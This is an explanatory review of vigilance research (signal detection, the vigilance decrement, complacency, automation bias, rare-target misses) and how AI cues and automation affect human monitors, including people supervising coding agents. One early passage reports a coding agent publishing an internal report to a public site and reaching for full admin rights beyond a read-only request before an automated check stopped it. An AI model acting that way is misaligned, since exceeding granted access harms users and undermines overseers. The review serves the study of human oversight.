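# How AI suggestions affect human vigilance in monitoring tasks

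## Monitoring tasks and how detection is measured

Vigilance is a person's sustained readiness to detect infrequent, unpredictable events. Radiologists, baggage screeners and air traffic controllers depend on it, and programmers who supervise AI agents now do too. Psychologists began studying it because of the Second World War, when radar operators became much less likely to detect a signal as their watch went on (Gawron, *The Watching*, 2019). This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and Norman Mackworth first reported it from the laboratory in 1948.

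Many people who do this work now use an AI that flags items, scores them or gives no alert. It can catch items a tired person would miss, but it can also change how often that person looks and how they interpret the absence of an alert. We need a few terms and some simple arithmetic to tell these effects apart.

### What makes a task a monitoring task

In a monitoring task, a person (the operator) watches for rare events or objects (targets) and can act on them. The watch is long, and the operator has little to do between targets except keep looking. Prevalence, the share of items that are targets, is often 1% or less.

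In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count radiology and air traffic control among the fields where lapses of sustained attention matter most. A radiologist may read a long list of head scans in which only a few show a fresh bleed. An air traffic controller watches a display for the rare pair of aircraft that come too close together. An airport screener checks X-ray images of bags, almost all of which are harmless.

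The newest case is the supervision of a coding agent, an AI that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's agent, Claude Code, can ask a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Most concern routine commands, and targets are rare. In one example, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both actions.

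Some of these jobs fit the description better than others. A radiologist has plenty to do on every scan, while a controller in quiet airspace may have almost nothing to do. The jobs also differ in how easy they are to score. Bags and approval requests come one at a time, so an analyst can count the harmless ones. A radar display runs continuously, so the number of "non-targets" in an hour depends on how the analyst divides it into intervals.

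When people monitor an AI, the target they must detect may be the AI's mistake. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose measuring overseers by how well they detect inaccurate or unfair outputs and how willing they are to report them.

### The forms a suggestion takes

A suggestion is any AI output that indicates what the operator should look at or decide. An alert interrupts the operator with a tone, a flashing line or a message that some measure has crossed a limit. A mark points to a place on an image. A score is a number, such as a probability, and the operator decides how high is high enough. One product can combine several forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a head-scan tool that highlights suspect regions and shows a probability of haemorrhage.

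An all-clear is an explicit statement that an item contains no target, whereas silence is only the absence of an alert. Operators can read silence as "nothing here", but the software may have crashed, never received the scan, or not been trained to detect the problem, just as a tool built to find bleeding does not flag a tumour.

The last form is the request for approval, called a permission prompt in coding agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode requests approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and several options: approve once, approve and stop asking about such commands, switch to automatic review, or refuse. It contains no estimate of how dangerous the action is. Nearly the same prompt can appear for a harmless test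 and a destructive deletion, so it is rarely correct as an alert.

Here too, the developer sometimes sees no prompt, since commands that only read files usually run without one. In auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the developer's place, and the developer usually sees no message from this safety check.

### Signal detection theory

An operator who judges one item can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

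| | Operator reports a target | Operator reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No target** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is hits divided by all targets. The false-alarm rate, F, is false alarms divided by all non-targets. The miss rate and correct-rejection rate add no further information, because they equal 1 − H and 1 − F.

Signal detection theory explains where these rates come from. Each item gives the observer some evidence for a target, and the amount varies. A knife seen edge-on in an X-ray image gives little, while a harmless bag with a metal ruler in it may give a lot. When plotted, the evidence from non-targets forms a bell curve, and the evidence from targets forms a second bell curve further up the scale. Where the curves overlap, no observer can avoid errors. The observer must choose a cutoff, called the criterion, and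 report a target whenever the evidence exceeds it. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) stresses that the evidence does not dictate where the cutoff should go.

Two numbers then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and measures how well the observer separates targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the curves. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

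d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A positive c means a strict observer, who wants a lot of evidence before reporting a target, and a negative c a lenient one. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

For an operator with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22. The signal and noise curves are a little over two standard deviations apart, and the operator is slightly strict.

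This allows a fair comparison between people. Wixted imagines two observers in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. They separate old from new equally well, but the second says "old" more readily. Radiologists faced the same problem in the 1940s, when colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that the disagreement was puzzling until researchers traced part of it to different criteria. Percent correct is even more misleading when targets are rare, because at 1% prevalence an operator who never reports anything is right 99% of the time.

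A strict criterion is no failing in itself. The best cutoff depends on prevalence and on what each error costs, and Gawron gives the rule for it:

best β = [P(no target) / P(target)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

β is another way to state the cutoff: how many times likelier the evidence at that point is to come from a target than from a non-target. Its natural logarithm equals c × d′. At 1% prevalence, with both kinds of error equally bad, the best β is 99. The operator with a d′ of 2.12 should then set c at about 2.2, and would detect only 14% of targets. If a miss matters 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best c is 0 and the same eyes detect 86%, at the price of false alarms on 14% of the harmless items. Most real monitoring jobs involve rare targets and costly misses at once, and the two pull the cutoff in opposite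 directions.

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ shifts with the criterion. Many researchers therefore report the area under the ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. The area runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and a d′ of 2.12 corresponds to about 0.93. Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate rather than d′, and "specificity" for the rate of correct rejections.

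### Why the hit rate alone is ambiguous

If the operator from the worked case detects 80% of targets in the first hour and 60% in the third, the drop could come from poorer perception, greater caution or, as Klein and Feltmate suggest, periods when the operator isn't attending to the display at all. The false-alarm rate distinguishes these three explanations.

| What changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
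|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first hour) | 60 of 75 targets, 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 60% | 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Lower sensitivity, same c | 60% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Operator looks away a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the operator's eyesight and standards are unchanged, but the formulas give both a lower d′ and a stricter c. An analyst who has only button presses could easily report two changes when there was one lapse of attention. Records of where the operator looked would show whether attention had lapsed.

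In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out a further difficulty. Classic vigilance tasks produce so few false alarms that a stricter criterion cannot measurably reduce them. An operator who starts with one false alarm per thousand non-targets might end with six per thousand because of poorer perception, or almost none because of greater caution. In a session with a hundred non-targets, the most likely count is zero in either case.

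It is also impossible to calculate d′ when an operator makes no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction replaces the false-alarm rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of non-targets. With this correction, an operator with no false alarms in 1,000 non-targets scores a d′ about 0.7 higher than one with none in 100, at the same hit rate. Small differences in d′ between sessions with almost no false alarms are therefore not very reliable.

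The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. An operator who has grown too cautious may need only an instruction to report doubtful items. If the operator can no longer tell targets from non-targets, that instruction will only add false alarms.

### What an alert or a silence is worth

An AI detector has its own hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′. But the operator sees only whether there is an alert, and has to judge from that how likely a target is. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of non-alerts that are correct.

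Both depend heavily on prevalence. For example, suppose an AI screens 10,000 items at 1% prevalence and flags 90% of targets and 5% of non-targets. These rates give it a d′ of about 2.9.

| | AI alerts | AI is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 90/585, or about 15%, so more than five in six alerts are false, even though most people would call this detector good. The NPV is 9,405/9,415, or 99.9%, so roughly one in 940 cases without an alert contains a target. An operator could check such cases for days without finding any of the ten missed targets.

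When half the items in a test set are targets, the same AI's PPV rises to 95%, and almost one in ten of the items it leaves unflagged is a target, even though the detector has not changed. In a laboratory study with plentiful targets, an alert is therefore much more believable than it would be at work, and the absence of an alert is much less believable.

Designers can trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, by moving the AI's threshold. If they cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% with d′ unchanged, the hit rate drops from 90% to about 73%. The operator then gets about 172 alerts instead of 585, with a PPV of 42%, but the AI misses 27 targets instead of 10. If the AI shows a score instead of issuing alerts, designers don't have to fix a threshold in advance, but the operator has to choose the cutoff.

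Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting as if a target is present when the AI alerts, and "reliance", in the narrow sense, to mean acting as if none is present when the AI is silent. "Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are broader terms for giving any AI suggestion, including silence, more or less weight than its accuracy warrants.

### Six effects that look alike

Misses with different causes look the same in an incident log. One screener misses a knife because it is the end of a long shift, and would have missed it without the AI. Two others miss it because of the AI. One has stopped looking closely at bags the AI leaves unmarked, and the other saw something odd but deferred to the all-clear.

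The second screener shows complacency, checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The third shows automation bias, letting a suggestion replace their own examination of the evidence. Automation bias produces omission errors, where the operator misses a target because the AI did not flag it, and commission errors, where the operator acts on a wrong suggestion. The effects can occur together, and one can lead to another. For example, after many false alerts, operators may rely too little on true ones.

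| Effect | What triggers it | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time on the task, with or without an AI | Hits fall from early to late in a watch |
| Complacency | A long run of correct AI output, often with other work competing for attention | The operator opens or looks at the raw evidence too seldom, even in periods when no error results |
| Automation bias | A suggestion that already answers the question | Omission and commission errors cluster where the AI is wrong, and exceed those of operators working without it |
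| Cry-wolf effect | Earlier alerts that were false | Responses to true alerts become slower or fewer as PPV falls, even if alerts are few |
| Alarm fatigue | More alerts than the operator can attend to | Responses fall as alerts per hour rise, even if PPV stays the same |
| Under-reliance | Distrust of the AI, or too much confidence in one's own judgement | The operator overrides correct suggestions, and does worse than better use of them would allow |

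## The decline in detection over a watch

The vigilance decrement occurs without AI, so it is the baseline for judging how an AI affects attention. Researchers can attribute a change to the AI only if detection declines faster or more slowly in operators who have it than in operators who don't.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. He examined their working conditions and built a laboratory version of the job, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes. A thin line like a clock hand moved in regular steps over a plain white background. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the observer had to report the double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

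Other laboratories also found that detection declined, though the rates differed. Klein and Feltmate, in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce three early curves from tasks with about 30 targets an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to a little above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

How soon the decline begins depends on the task. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, say that most of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which it appears within three minutes. Observers watch a series of images on a screen for the few that stay up slightly longer. The decline also occurs in jumping spiders. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate cite, people's detections fell from about 80% to 70% over roughly twelve minutes, and the spiders' fell from 57% to 40%.

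Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. In 1958 H. M. Jenkins got a similar benefit from breaks of only 30 seconds every five minutes.

If the observers had merely stopped trying, urging them should have helped at least a little, but it did not. Feedback did help, though this result is harder to interpret. Feedback could renew a person's interest, but it could also teach them how often targets occur and so change how readily they report one.

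### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about whether hits fall because observers become less sensitive to signals, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them, or have lapses of attention. The early experiments supported different explanations.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that observers became stricter about reporting a signal while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. But hits did not fall in that experiment, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain. In 1965 they had observers watch a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and look for slightly brighter flashes. After each flash, observers answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. Again, d′ did not fall.

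Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion in 1963. Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand for brief pauses. They found that d′ fell even with a forced choice, where the observer must pick one of the options offered, so a general reluctance to report can't lower the score. This is good evidence that a change of criterion doesn't explain the whole decline. It doesn't rule out lapses, because an observer who wasn't watching has to guess, and guesses also lower the measured d′.

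In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that the type of decline depends on the task, which would reconcile these results. He suggested that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. To test this, he had some listeners detect a tone hidden in a few of a series of noise bursts, where each burst contained all the information they needed. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if listeners grew stricter about reporting a signal, but sensitivity (d′) fell only for the loudness task at the faster rate.

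In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, averaging about 0.7 standard deviations between the start and end of the watch. The loss was not confined to Parasuraman's combination, which contradicted the rule.

Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the target stays in view. The classic experiments used brief signals, such as a double jump of a clock hand, but a fracture stays on the X-ray for as long as the radiologist looks at it. Their results may therefore apply more to radar and patient monitors than to still images such as medical scans or baggage X-rays.

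The modern argument is largely about measurement. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that recent vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to show whether people become less sensitive to targets or stricter about responding. To test this, they asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for the second group some were lures, creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only targets with lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the shift towards strictness remained.

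Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017, objecting to the theory, methods and procedure. Klein and Feltmate partly agree with them, because Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the older literature, including tasks with many false alarms. I think the two positions are closer than they sound. The lure experiment shows that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity in a word task, but a stricter criterion can't explain Jane Mackworth's forced-choice result.

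McCarley and Yamani (2021) found a way round part of the problem by varying the strength of the targets. They plotted how often observers reported a target against how strong it was, early and late in the watch. On such a plot, each explanation leaves a different trace:

- A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, since the observer now needs a stronger signal.
- Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep.
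- Lapses lower its ceiling, because someone who isn't attending misses even the most obvious target.

They found all three. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a much larger data set, collected by Luna and colleagues, they found lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. In the same data, the loss had appeared only among people whose false alarms were near zero from the start, as Thomson and colleagues would predict. Hemmerich and colleagues now regard a stricter criterion and lapses as the robust components of the decline. Three of them, Luna, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, also worked on the original data, so their view is not fully independent.

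The newest result supports a shift in criterion, rather than a loss of sensitivity, as the explanation for the decline. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people judge every image in a stream as short or long, so that failures to respond could be distinguished from misses. One image in ten was long. Hits and false alarms both fell over time, and the criterion rose with a slope of 0.068. The slope for sensitivity (d′) was −0.022, with a standard error of 0.020. Failures to respond also became more common, but they did not drive the change in criterion.

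The title slightly overstates those results. A 95% interval around the d′ slope runs from about −0.06 to +0.02, so sensitivity could have been falling nearly as fast as the criterion was rising. Answering every two seconds is also unlike most monitoring work, where hours can pass without a response.

The best-supported explanation for the decline in detection is that observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Lapses of attention have almost as much support. Sensitivity probably also falls in some tasks, but a study can easily find a loss of sensitivity where there is none.

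Some of this strictness may be sensible. A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that observers expect too many targets at first, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the true rate. An experienced screener already knows that targets are rare, and so has less to learn. If Craig is right, experiments with newcomers overstate how much detection declines among professionals.

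The cause of the decline matters to AI designers because it affects how a cue can help. If operators have looked away, a cue can draw their eyes back. If they have become overcautious, it can give them a reason to take doubtful evidence seriously. If they can no longer distinguish targets from non-targets, a cue helps only to the extent that the AI can distinguish them.

### Whether cues slow the decline

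The obvious experiment would compare a group of operators given cues with a group given none over a long watch. Two large simulations come close to this design, but each lacks a necessary comparison.

In a two-hour simulation, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones. Their tasks included handling two kinds of images, about 60 of each. In one kind, they counted green diamonds scattered over a map. In the other, they checked whether the automation had marked the enemy tanks and not the friendly ones, which was harder because the two types of tank differed only slightly in shape. The automation suggested an answer for each image, and the student confirmed or changed it. Its suggestions were correct 86.7% of the time for one group of students and 60% for the other.

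On the tank images, the students with the poorer automation performed steadily for about 45 minutes, got worse for the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so the recovery was probably a final burst of effort. With the better automation, the late decline lasted only about half an hour. Neither group showed much lasting decline on the easier diamond task.

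Reliable suggestions appeared to protect performance, but accuracy alone can't show whether students were still paying attention. A student who stopped looking at the images and confirmed every suggestion would score about 87% in the group with reliable suggestions and 60% in the other.

The students' confirmations make the second reading less likely. They accepted fewer of the automation's tank proposals as time went on, and the drop was larger with the poorer automation. They agreed with the automation more often than its accuracy warranted early on, and less often than it warranted by the end. The experimenters had expected the reverse, because they thought tired people would save effort by letting the machine decide. To explain the result, they suggested that judging the automation's proposals is a separate task that tired people may stop doing.

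Every student had automation of some kind, so the experiment can compare good suggestions with poor ones but can't show how people would have declined without any suggestions. The images also arrived about once a minute and each required an answer, which kept the students busier than watching for a rare event would have. That may be why the decline began so late.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested trained people on a task closer to their real job. They analysed data from 36 active-duty military personnel who searched sonar scans of the sea floor for threatening objects. In sessions with cues, the software drew a dashed circle around each possible target it found. The operator accepted or rejected the circle, classified the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The software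 missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the researchers withheld for security reasons.

Each person did four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Self-rated sleepiness rose from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. An alertness score calculated from wristband data fell from above 80 to 58, and scores below 70 count as impaired.

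| Sessions with cues | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| False cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Average time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

The hit rate barely changed, but the cues may not be the reason. Everyone did their one session without cues while rested, at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day, so there are no unaided searches after midnight for comparison. The operators might have maintained their hit rate without cues because they were motivated, because the sessions were fairly short, or because practice made up for fatigue. The time per session shrank, which could reflect practice or haste.

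The cues didn't help rested operators, whose hit rate was 79.4% with them and 78.7% without. The share of correct cues that operators rejected was also about the same as the share of targets they missed. This suggests that operators missed most targets after looking at them and judging them harmless, an error that circling the object does little to prevent.

Fatigue affected the operators' judgement of their own work. By the last session, their confidence ratings distinguished hits from false alarms less well, mainly because they had become more confident in their false alarms. This could matter at sea, where commanders use the ratings to decide what to send to investigate. Smith and colleagues report that trust in the cues also declined.

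The experiment also measured a different kind of fatigue from Mackworth's, because it compared sessions across a day and night without sleep rather than the first half hour of a watch with the last. People rated their sleepiness almost the same before and after each session, so searching added little to how tired they felt.

### When only watching is left

The sonar operators still had to search by scrolling through the scans, adjusting the contrast and measuring objects, and they had to judge every circle. A driver in a partly automated car has much less to do. The car steers and keeps its speed, while the driver watches the road and must take over when the system fails. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one such system on real roads, in which the driver had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles.

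In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested whether drivers' vigilance declines while they monitor an automated car. Participants watched for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also reacted more slowly.

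That experiment shows a decline under automation, but people also tire when they drive themselves. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, the same researchers, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), gave automated and manual driving groups the same 40-minute task. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), detections fell in both groups, but only the automated group lost sensitivity and made more false alarms over time.

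The rise in false alarms bears on the older dispute. Drivers who became more cautious about responding, or less attentive, would have raised fewer false alarms. The rise therefore more likely reflects a real decline in their ability to tell signals from non-signals, unless they had begun to guess.

Scanlon and colleagues then looked for physical signs of the difference. Their 28 participants each spent an hour driving manually in a simulator and an hour supervising the automation. Participants' eyes were closed for more of the time under automation, and the brain rhythms used as markers of fatigue were stronger. Both measures increased over time in both conditions. These signs of fatigue support the explanation, but they don't show that drivers missed more hazards under automation.

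Participants in simulator studies know that no one can get hurt. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues instead tested people on real roads in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with the automation on or off. While driving, participants also responded to a separate detection task, and their performance on it declined more over time with the automation on. The decline therefore also occurs outside simulators, though slower responses to an added task are only indirect evidence of how quickly a driver would notice a stopped lorry.

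Researchers disagree about why watching is hard. McWilliams and Ward emphasise underload, in which the task requires so little that the driver disengages or starts to daydream, and note that drivers often report a lower workload after automated driving. But Greenlee and colleagues' participants rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. Both findings can be true, since a task can require few actions and still take effort to keep doing.

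Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, found evidence for both accounts. An occasional task unrelated to driving reduced the decline compared with a driving-related task or no extra task. This effect looks more like that of Mackworth's telephone call than that of help with detection.

In their meta-analysis *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on. Some of what looks like a vigilance decrement in ordinary traffic may therefore be a choice to do something else, which is closer to complacency and need not result from time on the task.

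The driving studies include a manual comparison that the sonar and drone studies lack, so the evidence that automation harms vigilance is better than the evidence that cues protect it. The systems also do different things. A cue shows the operator where to look, while a car that steers itself takes away the actions that kept the driver involved and usually doesn't point out the hazards it has missed. For both reasons, these studies don't justify concluding that cues preserve vigilance and automation destroys it. An AI that marks suspicious areas on a scan is more like the sonar software, while one that handles every routine case and leaves the person waiting for an exception is more like the car.

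### Separating alertness from assistance

Even if a study included an unaided group, and hit rates held steady with AI but declined without it, the result would have two possible explanations. The AI may have kept the operators alert, or it may have found the targets itself while their attention faded as usual.

Researchers can distinguish these by looking at the targets that the AI misses. Suppose an operator detects 80% of targets unaided in the first hour and 60% in the third. An AI then flags 90% of targets for them, and we assume for simplicity that they accept every correct flag.

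| | All targets, first hour | All targets, third hour | Unflagged targets, first hour | Unflagged targets, third hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| The AI does the detecting | 98% | 96% | 80% | 60% |
| The AI keeps the operator alert | 98% | 98% | 80% | 80% |

In the third hour, the two explanations differ by only two percentage points over all targets but by 20 on unflagged targets. The hospital or airport may be content with an overall hit rate of 96% whichever explanation is right, but the operator is there largely to find the targets the AI misses. If the AI is doing the detecting, the operator's contribution has shrunk by a quarter with little effect on the overall hit rate.

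A study can also check this by switching the AI off late in the watch. If the AI had kept operators alert, they should then outperform people who had worked unaided throughout, at least for a while. Another option is to give an additional group tones at random moments that carry no information about targets. If those tones slow the decline as much as real cues do, the benefit comes from the interruption.

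The practical obstacle is the small number of targets. Smith and colleagues scored each session on five targets per person, or 180 across 36 people. If their software had flagged 90% of those targets, only 18 per session would have been left unflagged, far too few to tell whether the operators' own detection rate had fallen from 80% to 60%.

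## Reduced checking when the AI is usually right

A reliable AI can lower an operator's own detection rate in two ways, even at the start of a shift. Operators may become complacent and look less often at the items the AI leaves unflagged. Even operators who check every item may find targets among the unflagged ones so rarely that they start to miss the few that remain, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

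### What counts as too little checking

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note that most definitions of complacency have three parts: someone monitors an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. The third part is awkward because a researcher who infers complacency from a missed failure can't then use complacency to explain the miss. Researchers can instead compare how often people check with how often they ideally would.

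Suppose a gauge shows each fault for 30 seconds, and an operator with other work glances at it once a minute. The operator will miss about half the faults. Whether that is negligent or sensible depends on how often faults occur, how serious they are and how much the other work matters. Many experiments measure complacency by missed or slowly detected failures, but the number of missed faults isn't enough to tell whether the operator checked too rarely.

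### The flight-simulator experiments

The first experimental evidence came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its detection rate switched between low and high every ten minutes.

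After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than participants with the variable one. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that people had detected over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. The rate fell substantially once the routine took over and they had the other two tasks to do.

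The routine's consistency seems to have mattered as well as its quality, since some people in the constant condition had a routine with a low detection rate. Perhaps a routine whose performance varies gives people a reason to keep checking it. Merritt and colleagues describe another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working by hand.

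When monitoring was the only task in the 1993 experiment, the problem disappeared. Participants caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with automation that failed only once in a session. People were less likely to catch the failure if they had other tasks to do, and less likely to catch it late in the session than early. A single failure per session is closer to working life than a failure every few minutes. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use, which is about once in 5,000 working years for a single operator.

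Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained such results as complacency, which they concluded arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A tracking task goes visibly wrong within seconds if nobody attends to it, whereas the automated task usually looks fine, so attention moves to the manual work. Because the automation rarely fails, this usually does no harm, and the operator has little reason to check it more often. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone doesn't overcome it.

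Eye tracking supports their account. Merritt and colleagues cite studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. In two other studies, researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen and people still became complacent, so the distance the eyes have to travel is probably not the main obstacle.

Evidence from real cockpits is weaker. Gouraud and colleagues report an analysis of incidents in a NASA database where investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. It found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of them. But an investigator who knows that the crew missed something may be quick to conclude that they weren't watching.

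### Whether complacency requires a competing task

Later research casts doubt on whether complacency depends on competing work, and so on whether a hospital could largely prevent it by giving the person who monitors patients nothing else to do.

In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias among people who had only one task. The task typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and it was complicated to check whether the automation was right. They concluded that the bias depends on mental load, which a single hard task can impose.

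This finding challenges Parasuraman and Manzey only if automation bias and complacency share a cause, but they did argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. The evidence is also limited because few of the reviewed studies tested whether people using automation made significantly more errors than a control group.

An experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, also did not support the mental-load explanation. Participants used software that warns of prescribing errors. They overlooked errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on some alerts that were wrong. But these mistakes were no more common when the researchers made the prescribing more complex or interrupted the participants.

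Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking more directly, by how long participants viewed the information they needed to verify a prescription. Participants viewed it for a smaller share of the time when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, those who verified less made more prescribing errors. This is a correlation, and careless people may check less and also make more errors for other reasons. Still, the drop in viewing time is good evidence that people check less when software checks for them.

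Gouraud and colleagues suggest that when people have no other work, complacency may free attention that then drifts to unrelated thoughts, though they allow that the drifting could come before the complacency. They describe a study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots in a simulator what they were thinking about during the approach to landing. With more automation and nothing to do at the controls, pilots thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

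Daydreaming could explain how people with a single task become complacent. But if daydreams count as a competing task, every operator always has one, which makes the competing-task account hard to test. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that other work makes complacency more likely, and that removing it doesn't guarantee that people stay vigilant. The people who monitored so well in 1993 also worked in half-hour sessions, much shorter than a night shift.

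### Why people miss rare targets

Once a good AI has flagged most of the targets, the remaining items contain very few. Even an operator who resists complacency and inspects every item may then miss a larger share of the remaining targets. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target was cut from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

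*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval about 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, or d′) hardly differed.

Expertise made no reliable difference. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed more targets when they were rare, and describes the effect as stubborn.

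The pooled figure is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of searches. Few conditions had rates below 1%, which are common in real screening.

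A stricter criterion may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people usually give up sooner on searches without one. In *No stone unturned* (2026), participants rotated virtual cubes to look for a T on one of their sides. They missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, but spent no less time on sets of cubes without one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared the same two prevalences in 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

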